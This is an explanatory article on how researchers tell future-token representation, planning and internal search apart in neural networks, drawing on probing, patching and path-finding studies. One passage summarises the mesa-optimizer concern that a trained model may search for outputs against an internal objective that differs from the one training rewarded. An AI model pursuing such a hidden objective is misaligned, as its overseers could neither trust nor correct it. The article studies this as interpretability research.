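# Representing future tokens versus goal-directed planning or search in neural networks

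## What it means to anticipate, to plan and to search

A neural network that produces a sequence, such as words in a text or moves in a game, can carry information about later parts of the sequence before it produces them. In goal-directed planning or search, the network also works out alternatives, rates them against a goal and acts on the result. Both can lead to output that seems well prepared, so telling them apart requires examining the computation inside the network. It also requires careful definitions, since researchers use "planning" for both and for several things in between.

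A language model could produce the same line of verse in different ways. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written as far as "starving" without representing an ending in advance, then picked a word that suited both the hunger and the rhyme. It could have represented "rabbit" before writing "His", then written a line that led to it. Or it could have composed several whole lines, one ending in "rabbit" and another in "habit", rated them for sense and sound, and kept the best.

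The same seven words come out each time, so the text alone cannot show which of these happened. Intuition is not much help either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) recounts that the researchers expected the model to write word by word until the end of the line, but their experiments suggested that it held a word for the ending in advance. Other models may work differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign of a plan, and their working hypothesis is that the model settled on "habit" only at the last word, which they call improvisation.

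### How a language model writes

Language models work with tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the newline that ends a line of verse. One run of the network from input to output, called a *forward pass*, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the network again. This loop does not require the model to work out anything beyond the next token.

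The network is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the *activations*, and each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. One part of each layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. The other part, *attention*, moves information between positions. In a language model, attention can't draw on later positions, so position 12 can use information from positions 1 to 11 but not from position 13. Researchers write h<sub>ℓ,i</sub> for the activations after layer ℓ at position i.

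The network can therefore reuse earlier computation at each new token, because attention lets every position read the activations at earlier ones. Whatever it computed at the newline after "grab it" remains available throughout the second line. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce prediction errors at later positions as well as its own, so a network trained only to predict the next token can learn to store information that helps with tokens further on. How much a given model does this is an empirical question.

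### Four tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. If the probe does well on text it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict, from the activations at the newline, the word that a model would use to end its second line. Their probe multiplies the activations h by a table of learned weights W, adds learned constants b, and turns the resulting scores into a probability for each word, written softmax(Wh + b). They trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200 others.

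Even if a probe can decode information about a future token from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. A flexible probe can learn to do the task by itself, which is why Wu and colleagues insist on comparing it with a sensible baseline. A more serious problem is that the information can be present in the activations without affecting any later computation. Ma and Rui describe how this could happen with rhyme. If attention at the newline draws heavily on the last word of the first line, the activations at the newline will contain the sound of that word, and a probe will find it there. But when the network produces the rhyme, it can get the sound from the original word instead of from the copy at the newline.

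*Features* are directions or units in the activations that stand for one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit" or the sound "-ight". Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input, using a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero on any given text. Each entry tends to respond to one concept, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features. It is an imperfect substitute for the original network, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

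*Activation patching* directly tests whether a network uses a representation. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one relevant respect, such as a first line ending on "fright" and another ending on a different sound. They then repeat the first run, but overwrite the activations at one position and layer with those from the second run before letting the computation continue. If the model's next line now takes the other rhyme, the activations at that spot affected the ending, and the spot is called a *planning site*. If the line still ends on "night", the network got its rhyme from somewhere else or kept a second copy. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that if the two inputs are very different, nearly all their activations will differ, and patching then reveals nothing specific about planning.

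*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a network's activations. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) take the mean activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the mean for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token of a new prompt. If the model's next line then ends on a word like "rain", the direction has influenced the rhyme. Researchers can suppress or inject a single feature in much the same way. However, strong steering may put the network into a state that it would never reach on its own. For this reason, Nainani and colleagues draw no conclusion where steering produces nonsense.

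### From anticipation to search

These tools can support claims of different strength about a network. The weakest claim is *anticipation*, that the network holds information about what is coming, whether or not it uses that information to choose what comes before. Information about a particular token that the network will produce later is a *future-token representation*. A good probe is enough to establish such a representation.

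A model's activations can contain information about future tokens even when the model does no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations at the 4 could probably decode tokens several places ahead, because the current number determines all the later ones. Yet the model only needs to add two to the last number each time, and no representation of 10 plays any part in producing the 10 or the 8 before it.

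*Forward planning* also requires that an internal representation of a later token or concept cause the model to produce it, so removing the representation should stop the model from producing it. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the token must lie beyond the very next one. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas". If suppressing that representation keeps "Austin" from appearing two tokens later, the model planned forward. The word in between, "is", doesn't depend on this representation, because it can be predicted without knowing the capital of Texas.

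In *backward planning* the representation also shapes the tokens in between, so that they lead up to the target. Hanna and Ameisen tested a short case, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The article comes first but depends on the noun. In Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B, they found features for "accountant" active before the article. When they set such features to zero on prompts that call for "an", the probability of "an" fell. The direction of this change matters because a representation could alter the words before the target without making them lead up to it. Maar and colleagues therefore count backward planning as successful only if the intermediate words make the target more likely.

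*Look-ahead* means representing later steps in a course of action and using them to choose the present step. In a chess puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as an example, White wins only by putting a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move by itself loses a knight, but the rook move justifies it. A network looks ahead if it represents the rook move and this raises its preference for the knight move. Choosing "an" before "accountant" doesn't require look-ahead, because a learned link from the noun to its article is enough and the network doesn't have to follow through any consequences. The border is not sharp, since one can regard every token as a step, and a model that uses a whole line of verse to set up its last word comes close to looking ahead.

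*Search* means generating several alternatives, evaluating each against a criterion, and choosing based on the results. A chess player who sees that a knight sacrifice leads to mate, and plays it without considering any other line, has looked ahead without searching. Jenner and colleagues studied a single line of play and did not test whether their network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the same network takes more than one sequence of moves into account. If so, the network has alternatives, but to count as searching it would also have to evaluate them and choose based on the results.

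The couplet also does not establish that the model searched. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline. This would be expected if the model compared two endings, but equally if the sound of "grab it" called up two associated words and the stronger one prevailed. The scores that every forward pass gives to each token in the vocabulary are not sufficient evidence of search either, since a model that only repeated common phrases would produce them too. Because these scores are the output, they do not show that the network worked out alternatives and evaluated them before producing that output, as search requires.

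Planning generally requires more of a network than anticipation does, and search requires more than planning, but there are exceptions. A network could in principle search without looking ahead, by generating and comparing only single next steps.

### What authors mean by "planning"

Authors use the word "planning" for different points along this order. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, train probes on a model's activations for a prompt to predict facts about the coming answer, such as its length or which animal a story will feature. They count a successful probe as "response planning", which is anticipation by the definitions above. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise uses "plan" wherever a model's earlier computation carries information about coming tokens, and treats how far ahead the plan reaches and whether it includes alternative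 branches as separate questions.

The stricter definitions also differ from one another. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later token, and they require a causal effect only for planning they call successful. Hanna and Ameisen include the causal effect in the definition itself and use the term "latent planning" only when forward and backward planning occur together. Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing a feature remove the later token and also change the next token and at least one in between. This is close to backward planning, except that the tokens in between only have to change.

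"Look-ahead" also has more than one meaning. Jenner and colleagues use it only for representations of future moves that matter to the present one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses it to mean that a simple linear map can predict later tokens from present activations. The paper's explanation is that predicting neighbouring tokens takes similar features, which involves no implicit planning. So when one group reports that language models plan and another reports that a model improvises, they may not disagree about any fact. None of these definitions of planning requires a network to evaluate alternatives and choose between them.

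That omission matters for a worry that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raised about *mesa-optimizers*. These are trained models that search for outputs or plans that score well on an objective they represent internally. That objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. Evidence that a model anticipates a word, or writes towards one, does not establish that it runs such a search or has such an objective.

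## Which internal signs would show search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning algorithm fits the definition because it goes through possible plans and picks one that does well. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the only search took place when a human designer went through possible shapes. Image classifiers generally do not fit the definition either, even though training has optimized them to make few errors.

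The definition is hard to apply to language models because they score every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary counts as the set of possibilities and the score as the objective, then every language model is a searcher. But Hubinger and colleagues can't have meant that any ranking by score is a search, because an image classifier also scores every label and answers with the top one. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define".

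On a stricter reading, the network has to evaluate where a token leads before it computes those final scores, and a high score has to result from that evaluation.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, offers one way to make the definition more precise. Demski thinks people use "optimizer" for two different things. A *selection* process builds a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, and only the final output matters. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that might try many combinations of weights for a neural network. A *control* process acts in the world and gets only one path through it, so it can't try several and keep the best. For example, each correction a heat-seeking missile makes changes which corrections are possible next.

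A controller can use selection internally. A chess program is a controller, since every move it makes in the game counts, but it chooses each move by examining and evaluating many possible moves. A guided missile might instead compute its course from a formula. It would then have a simple model of the world and an explicit target, but it would not select among possible courses.

A language model writing text is a controller in this sense, because it can't take back a token it has written, and each token changes what can sensibly follow. This doesn't settle whether the model also performs selection inside the forward pass.

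Demski tries several criteria for separating selection from control, such as whether the process gets perfect feedback and whether earlier choices affect later ones, but he finds exceptions to each and doesn't claim a sharp border. He also objects to reserving the word "optimizer" for selection, because a powerful controller could pursue something harmful without any internal search. One reader replied to his post that a search runs on the system's own model of the world, so if that model is wrong, the search may achieve nothing in the world itself. Whether a system succeeds is therefore a poor guide to whether it searches.

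### Alternatives, consequences and values

Suppose a network steers a robot that has to choose between two doors. Door A leads to room C, which holds a reward of 10, and door B leads to room D, which holds a reward of 1. If the network picks door A by search, its activations should represent more than that option.

First, a network that searches should *represent several alternatives at once*. Researchers can train one probe for "go through door A" and another for "go through door B", then check whether both succeed on the same forward pass before the network selects A. But association can produce the same result without search. Two visible doors may activate two features, just as "grab it" may activate both "rabbit" and "habit" in a model writing a couplet.

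A searching network should also *represent the consequences of each alternative*. Researchers can test this by checking whether a probe can read off which room lies behind the door that the network is going to reject. If the probe can read off only the room behind the chosen door, the network may be looking ahead along a single path. If door B led to room D throughout training, the network can recall D from B, as it recalls "Austin" from "Texas", without computing what would happen. To rule out this simpler explanation, researchers need layouts in which the same door leads to different rooms.

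*A value attached to each alternative* can be present without search. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience how much reward each action tends to bring in the long run and stores that number. A probe could find such a system's values for A and B, even though the system has no representation of the rooms. To establish search, researchers would have to show that the value of B depends on what the network has just computed about room D.

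Probes alone cannot show that any of this affects the decision. To show that, researchers need to change only the value of a rejected alternative and see the choice flip. They could run the network on a case in which B is worth 20, copy the activations that carry this value into the original run, and leave everything about A alone. If the network now picks B, its choice depended on the value of the option it had rejected. Testing several values would help rule out the possibility that the edit simply pushes the network towards B. Raising B to 5 should leave the choice at A, raising it to 20 should flip it to B, and then raising A to 30 should flip it back.

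But a model-free system would also pass this test, because it too picks the higher of two stored values. A more telling test is to change only the representation of the reward in room D. If both the value of B and the choice change accordingly, then the network computes the value of B from its consequence.

### Changing the rewards and changing the map

Another sign is *immediate replanning when the goal or the environment changes*. In the revaluation test, researchers change the rewards or the layout without retraining the network and see whether its choice changes at once. The test is meant to expose a policy that has memorised the results of planning.

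*Learning through Internalization* (2026) formally defines what it means for a fast model to take over the results of a slow process. The fast model must run faster on every input, and its average loss over some distribution of inputs must be within a small number ε of the slow process's. Because the definition limits only the average difference in loss, the two can still disagree on a particular unusual input. A memorised policy may therefore match a planner on familiar mazes but fail when someone moves a wall.

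However, a system can adapt immediately to new rewards without search by using the *successor representation*, introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993). This representation stores predictions about where the system will go separately from the rewards it will find there.

Let T be a table of probabilities, in which T(s, s′) is the chance of moving from state s to state s′ under the system's present policy. Let R list the reward in each state, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value V of every state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward one step on, plus the reward two steps on, and so forth:

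V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves R as it is. As *Reward Bases* sets out in its derivation, one can treat the whole bracket as a single matrix M, so that

M = (I − γT)<sup>−1</sup> and V = MR

An entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. The system can learn M from experience and store it. When a reward changes, the system only has to multiply M by the new R.

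In the two-door example with γ = 0.9, A leads to C, B leads to D, and the trip ends there. No path is longer than one step, so M is I + 0.9T. Starting from A, the expected discounted number of visits to C is 0.9. The value of A is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the value of B is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the system picks A.

Suppose the reward in D rises to 20. Multiplying the stored M by the new rewards gives B a value of 18, against 9 for A, and the system correctly switches to B. Suppose instead that the rewards stay at 10 and 1, but the doors swap destinations, so that A leads to D and B to C. The stored M still predicts that A leads to C, so the system gives A a value of 9 and B a value of 0.9, and wrongly picks A. A searcher with an updated T would get 0.9 for A and 9 for B, and pick B.

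| Method | Original situation | Reward in D rises to 20 | A and B swap destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | A = 9, B = 0.9; picks A | A = 9, B = 0.9; picks A (wrong) | A = 9, B = 0.9; picks A (wrong) |
| Stored M, new rewards | A = 9, B = 0.9; picks A | A = 9, B = 18; picks B | A = 9, B = 0.9; picks A (wrong) |
| Search with updated T | A = 9, B = 0.9; picks A | A = 9, B = 18; picks B | A = 0.9, B = 9; picks B |

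The table assumes that the system has not yet had time to relearn M or its stored action values, both of which would adjust to the change after enough new trips through both doors. Changing the layout can therefore distinguish a system that searches from one with a stored M if the response is immediate, but changing only the reward can't.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used this contrast to test people. The 58 participants first learned two sequences of three pictures, each leading to a different reward. The researchers then swapped the two rewards in one condition, and in another swapped which final picture followed which middle picture. Either change made the other starting picture the better one. Participants saw the changed sequences only from the middle picture onward, then stated which starting picture they preferred.

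People who relied on stored values should not have changed their preference after either swap, while people who recomputed everything from an updated model should have changed it equally after both. Preferences shifted most after the rewards were swapped, less after the pictures were swapped, and least in a control condition where nothing changed. People also took longer to answer after the picture swap. Momennejad and colleagues explain these results as a mixture of stored successor predictions and fresh computation. A second experiment, in which participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle, also supported the use of successor predictions.

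The result undercuts the traditional interpretation of such tests. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers took success after either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning, which computes values from a model of what leads to what. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* likewise points out that ordinary model-free learning on top of a successor representation can produce choices that look model-based.

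Adapting to a new layout is better evidence, but it is not conclusive either. Between the change and the choice, a system can update its stored values by replaying remembered experiences, so that it only has to look up the result when it chooses. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates this process in people. A network with fixed weights can't learn this way, but it may have memorised the right answer if its training included the changed layout. The changed layout must therefore be one that did not appear in training.

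### More computation and other goals

A network that searches should produce *better plans with more computation*, because it can rate more candidates. Researchers can test this by giving the network extra steps before it has to act, or by comparing the plan that a probe reads from an early layer with the one it reads from a later layer.

A network can benefit from extra computation steps without comparing alternatives. For example, a signal could spread through a maze from the exit, one square per step, reaching starting points ten squares away after ten steps and twenty squares away after twenty. The network would solve harder mazes with more computation, although it never holds two routes and picks the better one. Seeing a network represent one plan and then replace it with a better one is stronger evidence of search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*,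 Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) suspect that their network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban sometimes considers variations on its plan.

Finally, *the same machinery should serve different goals*. To test this, researchers identify the components that produce a plan, replace the representation of the goal with one from another run, and check whether the same components now produce a plan for the new goal. A network with a separate memorised routine for each goal could pass a careless version of this test, because changing the goal would switch it to another routine. It is unlikely to pass if the goal and layout have never been paired before. But a stored M works with any set of rewards, so to show search, the network must also adapt to changes in the layout.

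Most of these imitations rely on information the network has stored in its weights about a particular layout. Describing a new layout in every prompt can rule that out.

### Transformers that find paths

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a network trained to find paths through trees, which are branching diagrams where every node except the root has exactly one parent. Each prompt lists the connections of a random 16-node tree in shuffled order, then gives a goal and the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the full path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

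The network mostly works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9, where 1 is the root and 9 is the goal. The first layer combines each connection into one position, so the position of "9" also holds its parent, 7. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. The second layer's attention then finds the connection that ends in 9 and copies 7 to the last position. The third layer does the same with 7 and copies 4. The network can now write 4 as the next step. Since the first layer only prepares the connections, six layers can climb five levels.

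Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If the third layer writes the node two steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. They swapped the outputs layer by layer, and the network kept almost all its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because it confirms what each layer contributes to the answer.

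For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at once. It stores these partial paths at positions in the prompt that it doesn't need for anything else, then joins those that overlap. Replacing the partial paths with ones from another tree made no difference to the network's predictions for paths of up to four steps and very little at five, but it changed the predictions for longer paths.

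The network also has a fallback, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The goal is always an end point, so when it is far away, a child that is an end point must be a dead end. To compute this ranking, the network adds to a node's score for each connection where it is the parent and subtracts for each connection where it is the child, ignoring connections that lead out of the current node.

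The backward climb shows several of the signs. It works for new layouts and goals, and it uses the same attention heads each time. But it does not compare alternatives. Every node has only one parent, so there is only one path up from the goal, and the network can find the right child of the root without evaluating the wrong one. The climb is goal-directed and reaches several steps ahead, but it is not search in the strict sense. The fallback does rank alternatives, but it uses a rule of thumb that does not test whether they lead to the goal.

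Trees may be too easy in this respect. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a single-layer transformer that can find paths in trees if it is allowed to write out its steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents as well as several children. The networks receive the graph's edges, a start node and a goal node, and must output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

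What the networks learned depended heavily on the training data. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on graphs that required more, even at distances that had occurred in training. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which all distances were equally common and shortcuts didn't help, and a network trained on these was nearly perfect.

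To find out how it worked, they changed individual attention weights and input tokens and traced which ones affected the answer. They think the network stores, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. If the set for node 1 contains 3, and the set for node 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. Because both sets can already be large, the distance they cover can double with every layer. They found this pattern in almost all the examples they analysed from the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

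Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3<sup>L</sup> steps across. The same architecture learns the general algorithm when trained on graphs within this limit, but when trained mostly on larger graphs, it learns a heuristic that imitates the algorithm by counting how many connections each node has.

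Saparov and colleagues also found that learning became harder as graphs grew, and that larger networks did not solve the problem. They conclude that scale alone will not make transformers search robustly, but they used very small networks and acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

### Whether parallel computation counts as search

The networks that merge sets seem to work out what is reachable from many nodes at the same time, rather than trying one route after another. This is close to computing a successor representation, M, while processing the prompt. M is the sum of the powers of the transition matrix T, and its entry for two nodes is above zero exactly when the policy can lead from the first to the second. If two doors swap destinations, a system that stored M during training fails, but a network that computes reachability from the connections in the prompt does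 not, because the prompt includes the swap.

There is a good case for calling this search. The definition requires alternatives, an evaluation of them and a choice that depends on the evaluation. The alternatives can be evaluated in parallel, as when a chess program evaluates ten moves on ten processors. The network meets the definition if it computes which nodes can be reached from each child of the current node, checks which of these sets contains the goal, and picks that child. This check counts as an evaluation even though its result is only yes or no.

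The evidence doesn't quite show this, because Saparov and colleagues did not test whether the sets belonging to rejected children affect the choice. They counted an example as explained if they could trace merges from every node on the correct path to the final answer. They also point out that the network could in theory store the nodes that can reach a given node, rather than the nodes it can reach. It could then look up the goal's set and pick the child that appears in it, without evaluating the other children separately. One could settle this by adding the goal to a rejected child's set, removing it from the chosen child's set, and seeing whether the answer flips.

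A transformer can also search one step at a time if it writes down where it has been. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. They prove that two layers are enough to do this efficiently on any directed graph, including those with loops, and that a two-layer network can learn the procedure from suitable training data under idealised conditions. In earlier experiments, Saparov and colleagues found that three-layer transformers could learn the same kind of procedure, though with more difficulty on larger graphs.

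In a two-layer network, each forward pass only picks a child that the written trace doesn't yet contain, or steps back if there is none. With more layers, the network can first check whether the goal lies within a certain distance of each child. Ma and Sojoudi give this distance as 1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup> for a network with k layers, where k is at least 3, which is two steps for three layers and nine steps for six. The deeper network therefore evaluates alternatives within a forward pass. The two-layer network searches only over many passes, with the written trace as its memory, so a researcher who examined a single pass would find no search in it.

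## Future tokens that can be read from ordinary text

Unlike the prompts given to a path-finding network, ordinary prose doesn't specify a goal, and it usually allows many acceptable continuations. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's activations contain information about tokens that it will write several steps later. The study used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

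GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The activations at "in" must lead to "New", because that is the next token. Pal and colleagues asked whether a single layer's activations at that position also reveal "York" and "City".

### How far ahead the information reaches

They first trained linear probes on 100,000 positions in the Pile, a large text collection that GPT-J was also trained on. They also used a form of activation patching, in which they copied the activations at "in" to the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. If the model then writes "New York City", the copied activations must have carried the information, since nothing in the new prompt suggests it. An ordinary prompt may not bring this information out well, so the researchers also trained an artificial prompt,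 ten positions long, to make the model reproduce its original continuation.

For the token after next ("York" in the example), the trained prompt matched GPT-J's own output more than 48% of the time. In the middle of the network, the linear probes reached about 25% and the stock phrases about 20%. A bigram model, which uses only how often each token follows another, reached 20.1%. The trained prompt's success did not depend on names like "New York". On names alone it scored 44%, and this fell only to 37% for the token two places further on.

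These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which tend to be in predictable passages. Also, when they tested for "York", they had already added "New" after the copied activations. The activations at "in" might therefore contain only the information that the text is about Madison Square Garden, from which the model could predict "York" once "New" was added.

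This is anticipation, but the model may not rely on the information, because in the original text it can attend directly to "Madison Square Garden" and doesn't need a copy stored at "in".

The information also seems to fade quickly with distance. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 samples from the Pile and tested them on 200 others, using one model from each of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes predicted the token that the model would write k places later, and a prediction counted as correct if that token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At eight tokens ahead, it was no better in any layer than a unigram baseline, which ignores the context and always guesses the most common tokens. They ran this test as a control for rhyming couplets, where probes do far better at a similar distance.

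The control shows that a probe cannot read distant tokens from just any text, but it doesn't prove that the activations lack the information. Pal and colleagues' linear probes recovered only about half as many tokens as their trained prompt did, so a linear probe can miss much of the information in a model's activations.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures the reach of this information without using probes. The researchers train an auxiliary network to compress a whole block of activations into one of a limited number of codes, from which it must reconstruct the activations as well as it can. They then count how often each code for the prompt occurs together with each code for a later token. From these counts they compute the *mutual information* between the prompt code A and the later code B, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

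I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the two codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) times p(b), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. If there are instead two equally common prompt codes, and each always occurs with its own later code, each of the two pairs contributes ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or half a bit, for a total of one bit. Because the compression discards detail, the researchers don't interpret the absolute amounts and only compare amounts within an experiment.

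One study trained small language models on an artificial grammar as a controlled substitute for natural language. The activations for the prompt contained the most information about the first token the model generated, and about a fifth as much about the token ten positions later.

The results were different for models trained to find routes through graphs. On four-node routes with the start and goal fixed, the prompt activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. On six-node routes, the information also did not decline steadily for nodes further along the route. The researchers suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues found in a network trained on trees.

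How far ahead a model prepares thus seems to depend on what its task requires. Using web text, the study found that among earlier activations, the most recent ones, in the last layers, have the most information about the tokens being written, though older ones were still informative. It did not measure how far ahead models prepare for real prose.

### Preparation or by-product

Wu and colleagues set out two hypotheses for how information about later tokens gets into a model's activations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something that does not help with the next token but will help with later ones. Under *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too. The Madison Square Garden example would be a case of breadcrumbs, because the model has to work out the city to write "New", and the result also helps it write "York".

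To tell the two apart, they changed how the network learns. Let ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the loss at position j, which measures how badly the network predicts there, and let θ<sub>i</sub> be the weights as used at position i. (A transformer uses the same weights everywhere, but labelling them by position makes it possible to separate their effects.) Normal training follows the gradient of the total loss, which is a sum over pairs of positions:

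∇ℓ = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j ≥ i</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>j</sub>/∂θ<sub>i</sub>

Terms with j = i adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there. Terms with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions, and only these reward pre-caching. *Myopic training* leaves out the j > i terms. A myopic network can still read earlier activations through attention, but training never adjusts those activations to make them more useful to later positions, so any benefit it gets from them is due to breadcrumbs. The *myopia gap* is the amount by which the myopic network's loss exceeds that of a normally trained network, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

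Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number x<sub>n</sub> and a coin flip. The correct output is usually x<sub>n</sub>, but with probability p the coin flip changes it to the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network. It is much easier to calculate one sine at every position, store it, and add up the stored values when the sum is needed.

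The normally trained network did this. Linear probes could read sin(10x<sub>n</sub>) from the activations after the first layer, and they couldn't have computed it from x<sub>n</sub>, because the two have almost no linear relation. At p = 0.3 the network's loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. Even at p = 0.01, where there is about a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine, the normal network's loss was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10.

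Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast in multiplication. They trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of ten. Predicting a padding zero takes almost no computation, so the network can use those positions to work on the answer. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the normal network was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 5%. Longer padding helped the normal network but hurt the myopic one, perhaps partly because a longer input makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

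Natural language gave much weaker results. The researchers trained several versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million short texts.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier activations | 5.33 |
| Earlier activations supplied by the normal model | 3.26 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gives the correct token a probability about 11% lower on average than the normal model does. Access to earlier positions reduces loss by 2.05 in the normal model (5.33 minus 3.28) and by 1.93, or 94% as much, in the myopic model. Breadcrumbs therefore account for nearly all of the reduction.

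The last row tests whether preparing for later tokens makes the normal model worse at predicting the next one. A model that receives all earlier activations ready-made can use all its computation to predict the next token, yet its loss is only 0.02 lower, so this preparation worsens the normal model's predictions very little.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. They started from models that had already been trained normally rather than training from scratch, so myopic training had to change what those models had already learned. If that takes longer in larger models, some of the growth in the gap could come from starting with pretrained models.

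Pre-caching is preparation, because the network computes something that is useful only later, but it does not amount to search. In the artificial task, the network stores a sine at every position without comparing options or choosing between them. For the larger Pythia models, the myopia gap measures only how much the preparation helps, not what it contains. It could consist of likely words, the topic of the passage or, in principle, a comparison of possible continuations.

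### Reading properties of a whole response

Dong and colleagues use probes to predict properties of a whole response, such as its length, before the model has written any of it, and they treat the probes' success as evidence of planning.

A prompt can determine a lot about the response without the model planning it. A request for a one-word answer usually gets a short response, so a probe can predict the length by detecting the request. Hanna and Ameisen, who require a causal effect before they call something planning, repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments to test whether the information about the response had such an effect.

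Their prompts gave the first sentence of a simple children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories in which the model chose one of its four most common animals, and trained a small probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and random guessing among four animals would score about 0.25. Dong and colleagues had also used Llama-3 8B and got similar scores.

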